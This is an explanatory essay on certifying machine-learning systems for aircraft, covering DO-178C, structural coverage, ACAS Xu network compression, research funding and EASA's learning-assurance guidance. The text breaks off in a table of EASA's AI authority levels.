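# Robustness and Interpretability in the Certification of Aviation AI

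## How aircraft software is certified and why a trained network does not fit

Certification is the process by which an aviation regulator finds that an aircraft, or a system or part of one, meets the applicable safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a rule, and then produces the evidence. Regulators examine software as part of a complete aircraft or engine and do not certify it separately. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that they do this because many hazards arise from unforeseen interactions between systems that seemed separate.

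The methods for examining software were developed for programs that people write line by line. With a neural network, engineers choose the general form, and a training procedure then sets its internal numbers from examples. This difference causes most of the problems described below.

### Failure conditions and their probability targets

Early in a design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or went wrong. They sort the results, called failure conditions, by severity. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five severity classes and the average probability per flight hour for each. The last column gives the assurance level, which is explained later.

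| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; a less efficient crew; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
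| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work | about 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no target | E |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The figure goes back to Concorde and the 1960s, when the British authorities estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

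The 10⁻⁹ figure rests on round guesses, and the FAA treats it with some caution. The agency does not allow any single failure to lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ when experience shows that the condition can occur.

### Why software has an assurance level and no failure rate

The targets make sense for a hydraulic pump because service records show how often pumps wear out, and engineers can combine those rates. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

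Software does not wear out, but a program that computes the wrong height for one combination of inputs will do so every time that combination occurs. A second computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so duplicating the computer does not protect against it. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures. *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022), a guide from Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools, points out that there is no agreed way to calculate a rate for design errors.

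Testing every possible input is also impractical. A program with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects, as reflected in assurance levels A to E.

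The accepted guide to that work for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. It consists of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence. Rushby counted 66 objectives for Level A in the previous edition, DO-178B, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. People independent of the developers had to carry out the work for some of them. DO-178C, the 2011 revision, kept this scheme and adjusted the list of objectives. It does not set a failure probability for the software at any level.

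This leaves a puzzle. The aircraft-level targets are rates, the software objectives all concern correctness, and a higher level just means more of them. How does more evidence of correctness buy a lower rate of failure? Rushby, building on work by Littlewood and others, answers with a simple inequality for the chance that software fails on a given demand:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect)

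"Perfect" here means that the software will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Aviation in effect sets the second factor to 1, so the developer has to meet the target through the first factor alone, by making it very credible that no dangerous fault exists. Rushby doubted that Level A work achieves 10⁻⁹ in this sense. Several incidents involving software had occurred after far fewer than a billion hours of use, which suggested an overall rate nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Rushby guessed that heavy testing of whole systems, for which developers claim no credit, supplied a factor of about 10⁻³ and that DO-178B supplied perhaps 10⁻⁴. These numbers are plausible, but nobody has measured them. They still show that the method relies on the possibility that the software contains no dangerous fault.

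### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test

ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. DO-178C applies once engineers have assigned a requirement to software.

Suppose an aircraft that lands automatically must warn its crew if it drifts to one side. The system requirement is to warn the crew when the aircraft is below 200 feet and more than 20 metres from the runway's extended centreline. Engineers first check that this requirement is right, for instance that 20 metres leaves time to climb away. Suppose also that the hazard assessment classifies an undetected drift as catastrophic, which makes the software Level A.

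The software requirement is more specific. Ten times a second, the program shall use the satellite position and the stored runway coordinates to calculate the sideways offset, and shall switch on the warning when the offset and height meet the stated limits. The designers also decide to average the last three readings so that one bad reading does not set off a false alarm. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement because the system requirement did not mention averaging. Under the standard, developers must pass it back to the people responsible for the system and its safety (FAA, *DO-178B/C Differences Tool*, 2014), who may well object because averaging delays the warning.

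Low-level requirements then specify the formula and the units, and a programmer writes the code. The main decision in the code switches on the warning if the offset exceeds 20 metres and the height is below 200 feet. A reviewer can start from that line of code and find the requirement it implements, or start from the requirement and find the line. Developers have to keep records of this traceability in both directions.

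The tests come from the requirements too. Some use ordinary values, such as an offset of 25 metres at 150 feet. Others are robustness tests, which feed in abnormal values like a lost satellite signal or a negative height. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. This measurement is structural coverage, and it gets stricter as the level rises. Statement coverage, required from Level C upwards, means that every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage, added at Level B, means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which, in the International Federation of Airworthiness's description, the tests must demonstrate that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision. Three tests do this for the warning:

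| Test | Offset over 20 m? | Height under 200 ft? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | on |
| 2 | no | yes | off |
| 3 | yes | no | off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the offset and give different results, which shows that the offset alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for height. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

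Coverage measures how thoroughly code has been tested, and Rushby finds two further purposes in it. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the criterion forces people to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. If a programmer left in a line that silences the warning at one particular airport, no requirement would describe it, no test would trigger it, and the coverage tool would report a gap. DO-178C accepts only tests that trace to requirements as coverage evidence, because a test written just to run the stray line would hide the problem.

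Rushby concluded in 2011, from incident reports supported by anecdotal evidence, that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The evidence is thin because companies do not publish their internal data. Still, if he is roughly right, the hard part of aircraft software is stating what it should do, and a neural network makes that harder.

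### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

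output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, the inputs 1 and 0.3 give 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the neuron outputs 0.4. The inputs 0.2 and 0.9 give −0.6, which the ReLU changes to 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The ReLU, or a similar function, allows the network to represent complicated relationships, because without it the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

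A runway detector takes the brightness values of a camera image as its inputs. Its final layer might output eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of the runway's four corners. A small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 values, so a first layer of 100 neurons, each connected to every pixel, would have more than 30 million weights. Networks for images usually have fewer weights because they reuse small groups of them across the image, but millions are still common.

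Nobody sets these numbers by hand. In supervised learning, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as training on data that pairs each input with a known answer, people first mark the runway corners on thousands of images. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, lay out the usual procedure. The developers split the images into training, validation and test sets. The training program runs a batch of training images through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the marked answers. It then works out how much each weight contributed to the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

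new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

This repeats over many passes through the training set. The developers use the validation images to check whether the network is merely memorising its training examples. They keep the test images aside until the end, then use them to measure the network's performance. They may then shrink the network to fit an aircraft computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. After that they freeze it, so the weights no longer change.

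### The same requirement in a runway detector

If the aircraft instead measures its drift with a camera, the system requirement, including the 20 metres and 200 feet, and the final decision in the code stay the same. Only the source of the offset changes. The network outputs the runway corners, and ordinary software calculates the offset from them.

The software requirement can still say that the corners must be correct to within, say, two pixels. The next step down is where it stops. Low-level requirements should describe how the program gets from pixels to corners, and nobody can write that description for wet concrete, low sun, snow and worn paint. The marked images take its place. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, put it this way: the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training instead of from "shall" statements.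 (The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know the conventional process from the applicant's side.)

A set of images makes a poor requirement mainly because its omissions are hard to notice. A reviewer reading a page of written requirements can ask why it doesn't mention wet runways at dusk, but would find the same omission among 50,000 photographs only by thinking to look for it. Training can also produce the equivalent of a derived requirement that nobody wrote down. If nearly all the runways in the images have approach lights, the network's output may come to depend on the lights without anyone reporting that dependence to the safety engineers.

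Traceability is also lost. Each weight helps process many different images, and its value, perhaps −0.0137, has no meaning that a person could match to a requirement. If the customer later asks for the network to handle snow-covered runways, no engineer can identify which weights to change. Retraining may change nearly all of them, and the old test results then don't apply to the retrained network.

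Structural coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, one test case can bring it to 100%. Programmers normally write a network as a few short loops that multiply, add and apply the ReLU repeatedly with different numbers. A single image runs every statement, whether or not it shows a runway. Some of its sums will be positive and some negative, so the one decision in the loop, whether the sum exceeds zero, comes out both ways. That decision has a single condition, so the same image also satisfies MC/DC.

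A stricter measure could require the tests to produce every pattern of active and inactive neurons, but n ReLU neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for a small network of 300 neurons. Even testing every pattern would not reveal which ones go with wrong answers. In ordinary code, a coverage tool can find an unwanted function because it tends to occupy its own lines, whereas in a network the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour.

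DO-178C can still be used to show that the program on the aircraft carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, although a program that correctly runs a bad network would also pass. This check is useful because developers train networks on powerful workstations and then move them to small embedded computers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the move can introduce subtle discrepancies.

Conventional assurance relies on a low value for the first factor in Rushby's inequality, the probability that the software contains a dangerous fault. If a trained detector misplaces the runway in one test image out of a thousand, and the rest of the system cannot tolerate the error, that probability is 1. The developer then has to show that failures are rare by counting them, which takes an enormous amount of testing when failures are very rare.

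### The industry's own list of gaps

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee of companies, regulators and universities. On 30 April 2021 the committee published a Statement of Concerns that describes these problems, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). It assesses whether each existing standard for software, hardware and systems is compatible with the way people normally develop machine learning.

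SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the committee to the FAA, summarizes the gap in three differences. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge that people have put into requirements and models. People cannot directly understand the design of a trained model, whereas conventional software is designed for people to read. Unlike source code, the low-level design that training produces does not trace to functional requirements.

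Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise further problems. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which is hard to predict or detect with the usual checks. Designers and users may be unable to interpret what a model does. Engineers describe a model's performance in probabilities, so the conventional aircraft systems that receive its outputs have to allow for that uncertainty.

The Statement compares documents and reports no experiment, and a sceptic could say that it only proves the standards were written for something else. It carries weight because companies that want to sell these systems wrote it with the authorities that would have to approve them, and because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed its concerns. An earlier industry study, finished in 2020 by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, reached much the same view. Both found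 the traditional methods insufficient on their own. The plan is to keep these methods and add learning assurance, a counterpart to them for the training process, through a new standard that EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed as under development.

### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Everything so far concerns a frozen model, which is a fixed calculation that gives the same corners for the same image every time. The common belief that such a network behaves unpredictably because it "learns" is mistaken. However, engineers lack a description of the calculation that they could check against what they wanted.

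Certification evidence applies to only one version of a design, which is a further problem for a model that keeps adjusting its weights in flight. Bello and colleagues note that any change to a frozen network reopens the entire qualification process. A detector that updated itself would become software that nobody had tested, and two aircraft of the same type would gradually end up running different software.

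The FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI for this reason and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, intends its first approvals for models that do not change after deployment. The first issue of the new standard likewise covers only non-adaptive models. A manufacturer can still use images gathered in service to improve a detector by retraining the network on the ground, freezing the new version and submitting it for assessment as a changed design.

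## Why aviation firms and governments pay for this research

Aircraft and avionics companies pay for work on robustness and interpretability mainly because they want to sell products that depend on it. Learned models can perform some functions that hand-written code performs badly or too slowly, but a company cannot sell such a function for safety-related use without a regulator's approval. The accepted methods for winning approval do not cover trained networks, so companies reason that they have to help create methods that do. This conclusion is the easiest part of their reasoning to doubt, because a company could leave the work to its competitors.

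### The commercial argument

Bezzecchi and colleagues say the industry wants machine learning for tasks such as interpreting a scene in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. Nobody can write adequate rules for interpreting such a scene, so the alternative to machine learning is usually a different instrument. Radio beams already guide automatic landings at well-equipped airports, so a camera is most useful where the ground equipment is missing or the signal fails.

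The case for learned flight-path prediction is weaker because conventional algorithms can also predict flight paths. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests good altitudes to pilots, uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Running the algorithm on a faster computer would bring much the same benefit.

Companies also hope to automate work that pilots do now. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts that AI applications in aviation will grow by 35% a year and that the world will be short of about 700,000 pilots through 2043. The growth figure comes from a market research firm and the pilot figure from Boeing, so both deserve some caution, but the trend is plausible. The NASA University Leadership Initiative's *Safe Aviation Autonomy* predicts that air taxis will make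 millions of flights a day, and their operators would struggle to put a pilot in each one.

The need for approval is hard to dispute, because the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. A company can make approval easier to get by selling a system that only advises the pilot. Collins chose its altitude function as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and the function needs only Level D assurance. But advice can still be risky. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners also advise the pilot, who has seconds to respond, and Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

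The lack of accepted methods is a bigger problem for some applications than for others. Christensen and colleagues point to work that fitted machine learning into conventional processes up to Level C for a few applications, including a network that reads runway signs. A company content with such functions has less reason to fund new methods than one that wants to automate landing.

A company can reasonably wait for others to do this research, since many of the reports and software tools are free to anyone, but companies that take part gain advantages that are hard to copy. EASA used its studies with the Swiss company Daedalean when it drafted its first guidance on machine learning, so Daedalean's products served as the worked examples. The FAA settles new questions application by application, and a company that has been through the process has staff who know what evidence the agency will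 ask for. It is hard to tell from outside whether these advantages repay the cost.

Many companies compromise by sharing the cost, which makes sense if rivals will benefit from the research anyway. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry consortium, ran the 2020 study of certification gaps and says its members agreed to publish the report to encourage further research. In France, Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault and others joined Confiance.ai, a four-year, €45 million programme on trustworthy AI, according to the news site ActuIA.

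### The ACAS X memory problem

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the best-documented case of a commercial need creating a research problem. It is the planned successor to TCAS II, which tells airline crews to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close but often raises false alarms. Its versions include ACAS Xa, for airliners, and ACAS Xu, which is for unmanned aircraft and can also order turns.

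Engineers computed the rules of ACAS X instead of writing them by hand. They modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next situation with a given probability. They then used dynamic programming to score every action in every situation, balancing the danger of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the situation s and chooses the action a with the highest score Q(s, a).

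The trouble is the number of situations. The table for ACAS Xu's turns has seven variables:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- its direction
- its relative heading
- the speed of the aircraft carrying the system
- the speed of the other aircraft
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

Seven variables with 14 values each would give 14⁷ combinations, or about 105 million. The actual table has 120 million, each with scores for five advisories (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side). Those 600 million scores take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, even after engineers shrank the table by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes.

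Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen judged in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that a version of the table under 120 megabytes would suit existing avionics. Even the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Christensen and colleagues. Modern chips could easily hold the full table, but aircraft still lack memory largely because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

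Conventional compression did not solve the storage problem. Storing each number in half the space would still leave a 1.2-gigabyte table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) tried "origami" compression, which folds the table along its symmetries and removes duplicate parts, but the 2018 paper reported that this could not shrink the table enough without harming performance. Decision trees, which reach a score through a chain of yes-or-no comparisons, produced a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of situations when limited to 100 megabytes.

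The researchers also trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It had about 600,000 weights and biases and needed 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. In 1.5 million simulated encounters it performed slightly better than the table, which the researchers attributed to smoother behaviour between the table's grid points.

The network performed well on average, but that did not show it was safe. When the table's instruction was to turn, the network gave the same instruction in 90–94% of situations. Many of the differences may be harmless, such as a weak turn where a strong one scored only slightly better in the table. But simulations cannot rule out a rare situation in which the network turns the aircraft into danger. Engineers can inspect a table entry by entry, while the network also gives answers between the grid points, where there is no entry to check against.

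The 2016 paper already acknowledged "significant certification concerns". Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) went further in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*, writing that no one can certify such a network for aircraft use without exhaustively verifying its safety. The concern was justified. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found dangerous behaviour in a compressed early version. Christensen and colleagues keep a small table beside the network to correct its known errors, an arrangement they call a Safety Net.

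Compression avoided the cost of certifying new hardware but added the cost of proving a neural network safe. It is unclear which is cheaper, and the answer will change as certified computers gain memory.

### The main research programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Assured Autonomy programme for land, underwater and air vehicles in August 2017. DARPA (2017) argued that physical trials alone could not show that an autonomous vehicle was as safe as a human-operated one, because they would take millions of runs and perhaps decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives little confidence about rare disasters. The agency wanted tools that would produce safety evidence during design and keep checking the system in operation, even if the system kept learning.

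DARPA's Explainable AI programme was based on the premise that developers, commanders and operators would not rely on AI recommendations they could not understand. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, the programme funded new kinds of explainable model, research on the psychology of explanation, and tests in data analysis and autonomy.

NASA's programme was closer to civil aviation. Under its University Leadership Initiative, a Stanford-led team with members from MIT, Berkeley, Raytheon and elsewhere worked on verifying networks for perception and planning. The team also wanted monitors that would detect when a network was uncertain and hand control to trusted software. NASA's *ULI Round 3 Awards* lists the project's dates but not its funding. Georgia Tech (2025) reported $6.7 million over four years for a similar project under the same initiative.

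Two linked research projects are based in Toulouse, where Airbus has its headquarters. DEEL, short for DEpendable and Explainable Learning, brings together researchers from France and Québec and engineers from industry. It studies explanation, bias, uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, has a wider programme on trustworthy AI, much of it on combining learned models with logical rules and mathematics. DEEL became part of ANITI in 2019, so their budgets may overlap.

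In Europe, EASA and Daedalean carried out two studies, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. The first asked whether existing guidance could apply to a network that guides landings by camera. The second used a system for spotting other aircraft and examined deployment, explainability and safety assessment. Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis later carried out the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which EASA managed. EASA wanted concrete means of compliance for assessing whether data are representative and whether a model generalises and is robust.

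The FAA has sponsored similar work. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluates verification methods and ways to limit the harm from a faulty model. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), GE researchers Paul, Prince and colleagues worked out how to argue for the safety of a hypothetical Level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown.

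The DARPA figures below come from *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), a budget document that covers only three fiscal years, and the figure for the last year is a request. The figures for the Toulouse projects come from IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute that helps run DEEL, and from ANITI (2024).

| Programme | Sponsor | Dates | Published budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | announced 2017 | $58.8 million for 2018–2020 |
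| Explainable AI | DARPA | 2017–2021 | $62.3 million for 2018–2020 |
| Safe Aviation Autonomy | NASA | September 2020 to August 2024 | none in the award notice |
| DEEL, first phase | French and Québec partners, public and private | 2018–2023 | €30 million |
| ANITI | French state, region, universities and industry | since 2019 | €90 million planned in 2024 |
| Neural-network design assurance studies | EASA and Daedalean | 2020 and 2021 | none in the announcement |
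| MLEAP | European Union, through EASA | two years, ending in 2024 | none in EASA's announcement |
| Safety assurance research | FAA | September 2021 to September 2024 | none in the report's summary |

ANITI's plan called for €30 million from industry, €20 million each from the national research agency and academic institutions, and €10 million each from the region and other sources. The industry and regional amounts were targets. Although ANITI is in a city full of aerospace companies, two thirds of the planned funding was to come from outside industry.

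### Why governments contribute

Once a regulator accepts a way to show that a network is robust, every manufacturer can use it, including those that paid nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less than the method is worth to the industry. Public funding makes up part of the shortfall and lets the funder ask for open publication. Public funders also have local interests. ANITI lists economic development among its missions, alongside research and training, and the regional government contributes to its budget.

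Regulators need their own knowledge of neural networks, because an agency that learns about them only from applicants will struggle to question the applicants' claims. In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies, and the FAA responded with its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*. FAA (2024) also lists the readiness of the agency's workforce among its AI safety initiatives.

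EASA's work with Daedalean was a quick way to gain that knowledge, but it carried a risk. Daedalean was developing the kind of product that the guidance would govern, so it had an interest in rules that suited its designs. The joint announcement on the second study, carried by AVweb (2021), described the results as opening the door to certification, which Daedalean hoped to obtain. Publication limits the risk, since competitors and academics could read 113 of the report's 136 pages. The MLEAP team also included a public laboratory, although another member belonged to Airbus.

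The armed forces have their own reasons to pay. DARPA's budget document describes military operations that move faster than unaided people can follow, and unmanned systems that must work in contested and uncertain surroundings. Civil aviation also benefits. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's testing office, says the tools should be useful in commercial products too. They don't fit civil needs perfectly, because DARPA wanted to assure systems that keep learning in service, while civil regulators are starting with frozen models.

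### Methods, reports and acceptance

Assured Autonomy produced working tools as well as reports in its first 18 months. A team from Berkeley, Collins and Boeing tested a small aircraft that steered itself along an airfield. Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit analysed the design against formal specifications, and a separate safety component monitored for abnormal inputs during the run. When an obstacle appeared, the system steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described this as a success, but the programme manager added that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. Taxiing is also an easier test than flight, because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

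DEEL has the clearest list of results. Its first phase produced more than 80 publications, eight software libraries and over 100 deliveries to industrial partners. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* describes free tools for explaining a network's outputs, attaching calibrated uncertainty to them and detecting unfamiliar images. The project also offers LARD, a set of more than 17,000 synthetic runway images and over 1,800 labelled pictures from real landings. A company developing a runway detector could use these tools and images today.

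The regulators' studies produced mostly documents, which was largely their purpose. The first study by EASA and Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process, which adds steps for data and training to the usual V-shaped sequence of design and testing. EASA built its guidance around this process and used early findings from MLEAP in the guidance's second issue. These documents describe what a manufacturer should demonstrate, often without specifying a method.

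Acceptance has come more slowly than tools or guidance. The FAA-sponsored report of June 2026 still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, almost five years after the work began. The GE report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. Funders evidently consider the problem unsolved, since NASA announced about $30 million in August 2026 for four more university projects, including a four-year Stanford project on avionics that contain machine learning.

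A tool helps a manufacturer win approval only if a regulator agrees to accept its results as evidence. Collins reached such an agreement with the FAA for its altitude function, which a pilot can ignore. For a Level A function like GE's runway alignment system, the researchers had to invent a product so they could study the argument for approving it.

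## What regulators would accept as proof of safety

EASA and the FAA both want a manufacturer to show that a trained network does its job under stated conditions. EASA is starting with general objectives that every applicant can read in advance. The FAA instead agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide, and plans to write broader guidance once it has experience with real products. A joint industry committee is drafting a standard that both agencies could accept. The European rules and the joint standard were still drafts in autumn 2026.

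### Learning assurance, the constituent and the operating conditions

EASA proposed learning assurance in 2021. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency reasoned that assurance should focus on whether the data are correct and complete, and on checking the learning itself. It expected the main difficulty to be guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new operational data.

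Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the definition of learning assurance from EASA's guidance, which resembles that of development assurance. Learning assurance means all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise, and be robust enough. The errors are faults in the learning process, such as mislabelled images or a gap in the data. A detector that misplaces the runway in one image out of a thousand can still pass if its requirements allow that rate.

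These actions apply to a machine-learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat this set as a single entity for assurance. It may consist of hardware, software or both. For a runway detector, it would include the code that crops and rescales the camera image, the network, and the code that converts the network's outputs into corner positions. Assessing these parts together makes sense because a correct network gives wrong answers if the code before it scales brightness values differently from the training program.

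The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the constituent is meant to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system. The operational domain might specify daylight landings at listed airports with visibility above five kilometres. The ODD would express these conditions as factors that affect the network, such as the sun's angle to the camera, the contrast between runway and grass, and the distance to the threshold.

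The ODD partly makes up for the loss of traceability, because engineers can at least show that the network produced a corner position under conditions they had declared and tested. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of EASA's latest guidance, the agency calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability.

### A runway detector in the W-shaped process

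The W-shaped process, which EASA and the joint committee both use, adds a V for learning to the usual V of design and testing. The learning V produces a verified model, and the implementation V turns it into part of an aircraft.

The camera-based drift warning is again the example, but here it only supports a pilot who can see the runway, and the hazard assessment gives it assurance Level C. (EASA and the draft standard do not yet accept trained models at Levels A and B.) The figures below are illustrative. The codes refer to objectives in EASA's guidance, with DM for data management and LM for the learning process.

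**Requirements.** The system requirement keeps its limits of 200 feet and 20 metres. Engineers derive a requirement for the constituent from it, for instance that all four corners must be within two pixels of their true positions in 99.9% of images across the ODD. They then check whether two pixels is accurate enough. If the camera is 640 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees, two pixels correspond to an eighth of a degree. An aircraft on a normal three-degree approach passes 200 feet about 1.2 kilometres from touchdown, where an eighth of a degree is roughly 2.5 metres. This error is small compared with the 20-metre limit, provided another sensor supplies the aircraft's heading accurately.

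**Data management.** The engineers set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the images and verify that the images meet them (DM-07 and DM-08). They also record where each image came from and how they prepared it. The training and test images should come from different landings, because consecutive frames of one landing are nearly identical and would make the test too easy.

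Completeness is the hardest of these to show. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. The agency suggests dividing the conditions into cells and checking how much data each cell holds and how stable the model is there. Three parameters, each divided into ten ranges, give 1,000 cells, so 50,000 images would average 50 per cell. Eight parameters give 10⁸ cells, and the same images could cover at most 0.05% of them. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations and merge cells that look alike to the network, but they have to justify each decision.

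Developers document every step of training, from the choice of network to the final optimisation, so that an auditor can trace any version of the model back to its raw data. If they want certification credit for the training tools, they must qualify them (LM-03), which means showing that they are reliable enough for the purpose. EASA prefers applicants to rely on these tools as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model.

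To verify the model, the developers measure its performance on independent images against the metrics they chose earlier (LM-02 and LM-05). They must also give quantifiable bounds on generalisation (LM-04), meaning a justified limit on how much worse the model could perform on new images. They test its robustness to noise, small disturbances and adverse conditions.

The results have to cover the whole ODD (LM-16), because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose low sun appears in 0.2% of the test images and the detector fails on half of those. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall failure rate is 0.1%, which just meets the requirement. But a pilot landing towards a low sun would get a wrong answer half the time.

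To implement the model, engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. They must document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour (LM-06). From this stage on, the existing standards DO-178C (software) and DO-254 (electronic hardware) apply.

Tests of individual software and hardware items cannot show that the installed model still matches the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the draft standard requires a check of this after integration. Engineers could run the same images through both versions and compare the corners each one outputs. They would then test the complete chain from camera to warning, including the real lens and the delay between image and output. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, it must determine which evidence to produce again.

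### EASA's levels and objectives

EASA classifies applications by how much authority people give the AI. The descriptions in this table combine a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) with mefby's account of the sub-levels. The examples are hypothetical.

| AI level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision | Sorting landing images after a flight |
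| 1A | The AI improves what a person perceives | Outlining the runway on a display |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose, and the person decides | Suggesting that the pilot abandon the landing |
| 2A | The AI acts automatically to help a person reach a goal, and the person can override it | Steering towards the centreline while the pilot watches |
| 2B | The AI and the person share a goal and an understanding of the situation | Dividing the tasks of an approach with the pilot |
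| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person can step in when alerted | Landing a drone with a remote supervisor |
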